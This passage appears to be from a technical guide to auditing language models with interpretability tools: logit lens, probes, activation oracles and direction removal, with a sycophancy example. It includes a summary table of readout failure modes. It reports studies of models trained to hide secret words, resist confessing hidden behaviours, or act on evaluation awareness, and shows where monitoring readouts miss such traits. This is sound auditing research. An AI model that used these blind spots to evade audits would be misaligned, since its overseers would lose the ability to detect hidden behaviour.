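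If there is no list of expected tokens in advance, the researcher can mix the real list of tokens with 19 lists produced from shuffled labels and ask a blinded judge which one fits a model that flatters users. A judge who guesses at random will be right 5% of the time. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) uses a related control that pairs each case with interpretability evidence from a different case. If an auditor finds the mismatched evidence just as useful, the conclusion doesn't depend on what the evidence shows about the case.

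*The Model Organism Lottery* swaps judges between models to estimate what its lens readouts would score by chance. For example, a judge looking for Italian food also scores tokens from the model that mentions submarines. Many of the scores for the real quirks were below this chance level.

### Activation oracles

If the probe succeeds and the lens doesn't, a stronger readout may describe what the probe detects. Patchscope is one option that takes little compute. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares it with the logit lens on 8,864 reasoning steps, checking each for signs that the model already favoured the correct answer. At middle layers, Patchscope found such signs in 24.4% of steps where the lens did not, and the lens almost never found signs that Patchscope missed. Some of the extra findings could still be false positives, because comparing two readouts doesn't establish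 which one is right.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It is usually a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra weights. The researcher inserts activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and asks something like "How does the model intend to treat the user?" *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained four oracles on about a million examples each, using activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model. Training took 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. The oracles worked on fine-tuned versions of the same models without further training.

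An oracle can answer in phrases and combine information from many tokens. But in more than half of its training examples, the task is to identify words near the activation, so it becomes good at reconstructing text. It can then recover the surrounding text and answer from that, a confound known as text inversion. Given an activation from the middle of "What a brilliant question", it could report flattery just by recovering the word "brilliant".

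*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a blog post from March 2026, used 54 short pieces of neutral text to test whether an activation oracle can detect differences in a model's state when the text is identical. Each piece appeared once after a complete problem and once after a problem with missing information. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. For complete problems, its answer was that something was missing 59% of the time.

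Vague and invented answers were common too. A judge model rated 49.4% of the oracle's descriptions of reasoning as generic. On a puzzle about melting ice cubes, the oracle described the model as considering how many eggs two hens laid. When asked which number the model was about to give, the oracle answered "10" or "12" for problems with answers as different as −8,369 and 138.

The sycophancy results are inconsistent. The post reports an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60 for detecting replies in which Qwen3-32B had given in to a user's preference. A linear probe scored 0.77, but it was tested on its own training data. The dataset had ten prompts with the preference and ten without. If those were all the test examples, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.13, which is too large to show whether either readout works.

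Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report an AUROC of 0.83 for an original oracle on a similar task. Its accuracy was only 0.50 because it answered "No" by default, but the relative scores of "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases. Bauer and colleagues think this tendency to answer "No" explains the poor results in the blog post. It can't be the full explanation, since the post reports AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The test examples or the model may account for the rest.

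Bauer and colleagues also improved the training, which raised their score for avoiding invented content from 68.8% to 84.6%. In another remedy, which needs no training, the researchers sampled ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. On models that conceal a secret word, this raised the oracle's accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Checking for agreement protects against random inventions more than systematic ones, such as the repeated "10" and "12".

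The number of tokens an oracle reads also matters. When asked why a model was about to revise its reasoning, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with activations from only the last token and 2.10 with those from the last 50. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles for specific tasks, the oracles matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. A researcher with labels may therefore gain little from using an oracle for detection, but an oracle has the advantage of being able to suggest what to look for.

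If an activation oracle doesn't report a trait, the researcher needs a positive control to check that the oracle can report it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots in fine-tuned oracles, where an activation may contain a particular concept that the oracle can't describe. A researcher could test for such a blind spot by asking the oracle about a model instructed to flatter. The oracle's stated confidence is a poor substitute for this test. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that, in oracles whose activations the researchers had steered, written confidence gives almost no information about whether an answer is correct.

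The evaluation-awareness study shows why researchers need to search the same settings for an oracle's baseline as for the oracle itself. The oracle's best setting had a median AUROC of 0.632, compared with 0.362 for the same setting with the extra weights switched off. But the researchers had picked that setting from 18 because it worked best for the oracle. When they picked the best of the 18 for the model without the extra weights, it reached 0.580, so the oracle's advantage shrank from 0.27 to 0.05.

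Scores far below 0.5 also contain information. On two benchmarks, the model without the extra weights scored 0.196 and 0.294. Reversing its answers would give 0.804 and 0.706, compared with the oracle's 0.716 and 0.702. The oracle's training may have done more to correct reversed answers than to add information.

In the flattery example, suppose the oracle predicts praise before 120 of the 200 flattering replies and 60 of the 200 plain ones, while a language model given only the prompts predicts it before 110 and 70, respectively. Most of the oracle's success could come from the prompts, so its answers add little to the probe's result.

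### Comparisons of auditing tools

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran their auditing agent 16 times on each of the 56 models with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion on many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating many user messages | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of many replies | 51.6% |
| Steering with an honesty direction | 22.3% |

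The best tools didn't read activations. Five activation-based tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had milder training against confessing. On models with stricter training against confessing, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. They still helped in individual cases. On one model that opposes AI regulation, activation oracles found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 for ordinary chat.

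The paper gives no overall figure for the logit lens, and the seven checks give several reasons for caution about its finding that the lens helped little. The lens read a single layer, 50 of 80, on 50 generic prompts, where behaviours with a narrow trigger were probably inactive. It read the trained model's activations without subtracting the original's, so components the two share could dominate the word list. Sheshadri and colleagues also kept only positions where the lens's predictions differed strongly from the model's output. They chose that filter because it gave the most evidence on 12 development models, but a mismatch in coordinates would also produce large differences. The result is good evidence against this version of the lens, but weaker evidence against the lens in general.

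*The Model Organism Lottery* compared readouts on models that show the same quirk about equally often but learned it in different ways. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another quirky model's replies. Most readouts did better when they could compare the trained model with the original. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless, so the percentages may not carry over to flattery in a large model. But the comparison is good evidence that an empty readout doesn't mean the behaviour is weak.

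### Removing the direction

The last check is whether the direction affects the behaviour. A failed intervention is easy to misread when the direction is noisy. Projecting out a direction whose cosine with the trait is 0.42 leaves

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.42^2} \approx 0.91$$

or 91% of the trait difference in place. The model could depend entirely on that difference and go on flattering almost as before. The researcher therefore collects more prompts until she has 2,000 examples per group. The cosine rises to 0.83, and removing the new direction leaves 56% of the difference. Suppose flattery now falls from 50% of replies to 35%, the replies stay coherent, and removing directions from shuffled labels leaves flattery between 48% and 51%.

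In the evaluation-awareness study, one direction worked well for steering but poorly as a readout. Adding it raised the marker's rate from 5.0% to 40.8% on harmful requests and from 14.8% to 37.5% on real user conversations. But on the user conversations, reading the same direction just before the reasoning predicted the marker with an AUROC of 0.477, slightly below chance (0.5).

In the flattering model, the trait was active on the recorded prompts, a probe detected it on new ones, and removing its direction reduced it. It didn't appear in the lens's top 20 words because the direction overlaps with many words, but only slightly with each. If the checks had found nothing, the researcher could have reported a limit, for example that no single-token signal stronger than 0.5 was present at layer 16 on these prompts. That is more informative than reporting that the model has no flattery direction.

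| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely shows the trait on the recorded prompts | Trait inactive or absent | Find prompts that trigger it and record again |
| The lens at the last layer doesn't match the output | Software error, such as normalising twice | Fix the code and repeat |
| The readout misses a strong planted signal | Noise or outlier coordinates | Add examples, check outliers, leave out the first tokens |
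| The readout finds planted token vectors but not praise on instruction | Wrong coordinates, or no matching token | Jacobian lens, Patchscope, average over a word list |
| Two random halves agree no better than shuffled data | Noise, or a trait that cancels across contexts | Add examples, compute a direction for each context |
| Random halves agree, but the direction fails on new topics | Confound, or a direction that depends on context | Balance the data, combine several sources |
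| The probe works, but the difference in means doesn't | Unrelated variance | Correct for the covariance within groups |
| The probe works, but the word list is empty | Trait spread over many words, or not in verbalizable form | Score a word list chosen in advance, then remove the direction |
| The probe finds a planted signal but not the trait | Trait elsewhere, nonlinear or too weak | Other layers and tokens, a nonlinear probe, an oracle |
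| Only the best of many settings works | Chance | Permutation test on the maximum, then new data |
| The oracle does no better than a model that sees only the text | Text inversion | Same tokens after different contexts |
| Removing the direction changes nothing | Noisy direction, several directions, or mere correlation | More examples, several directions, an intervention known to work |
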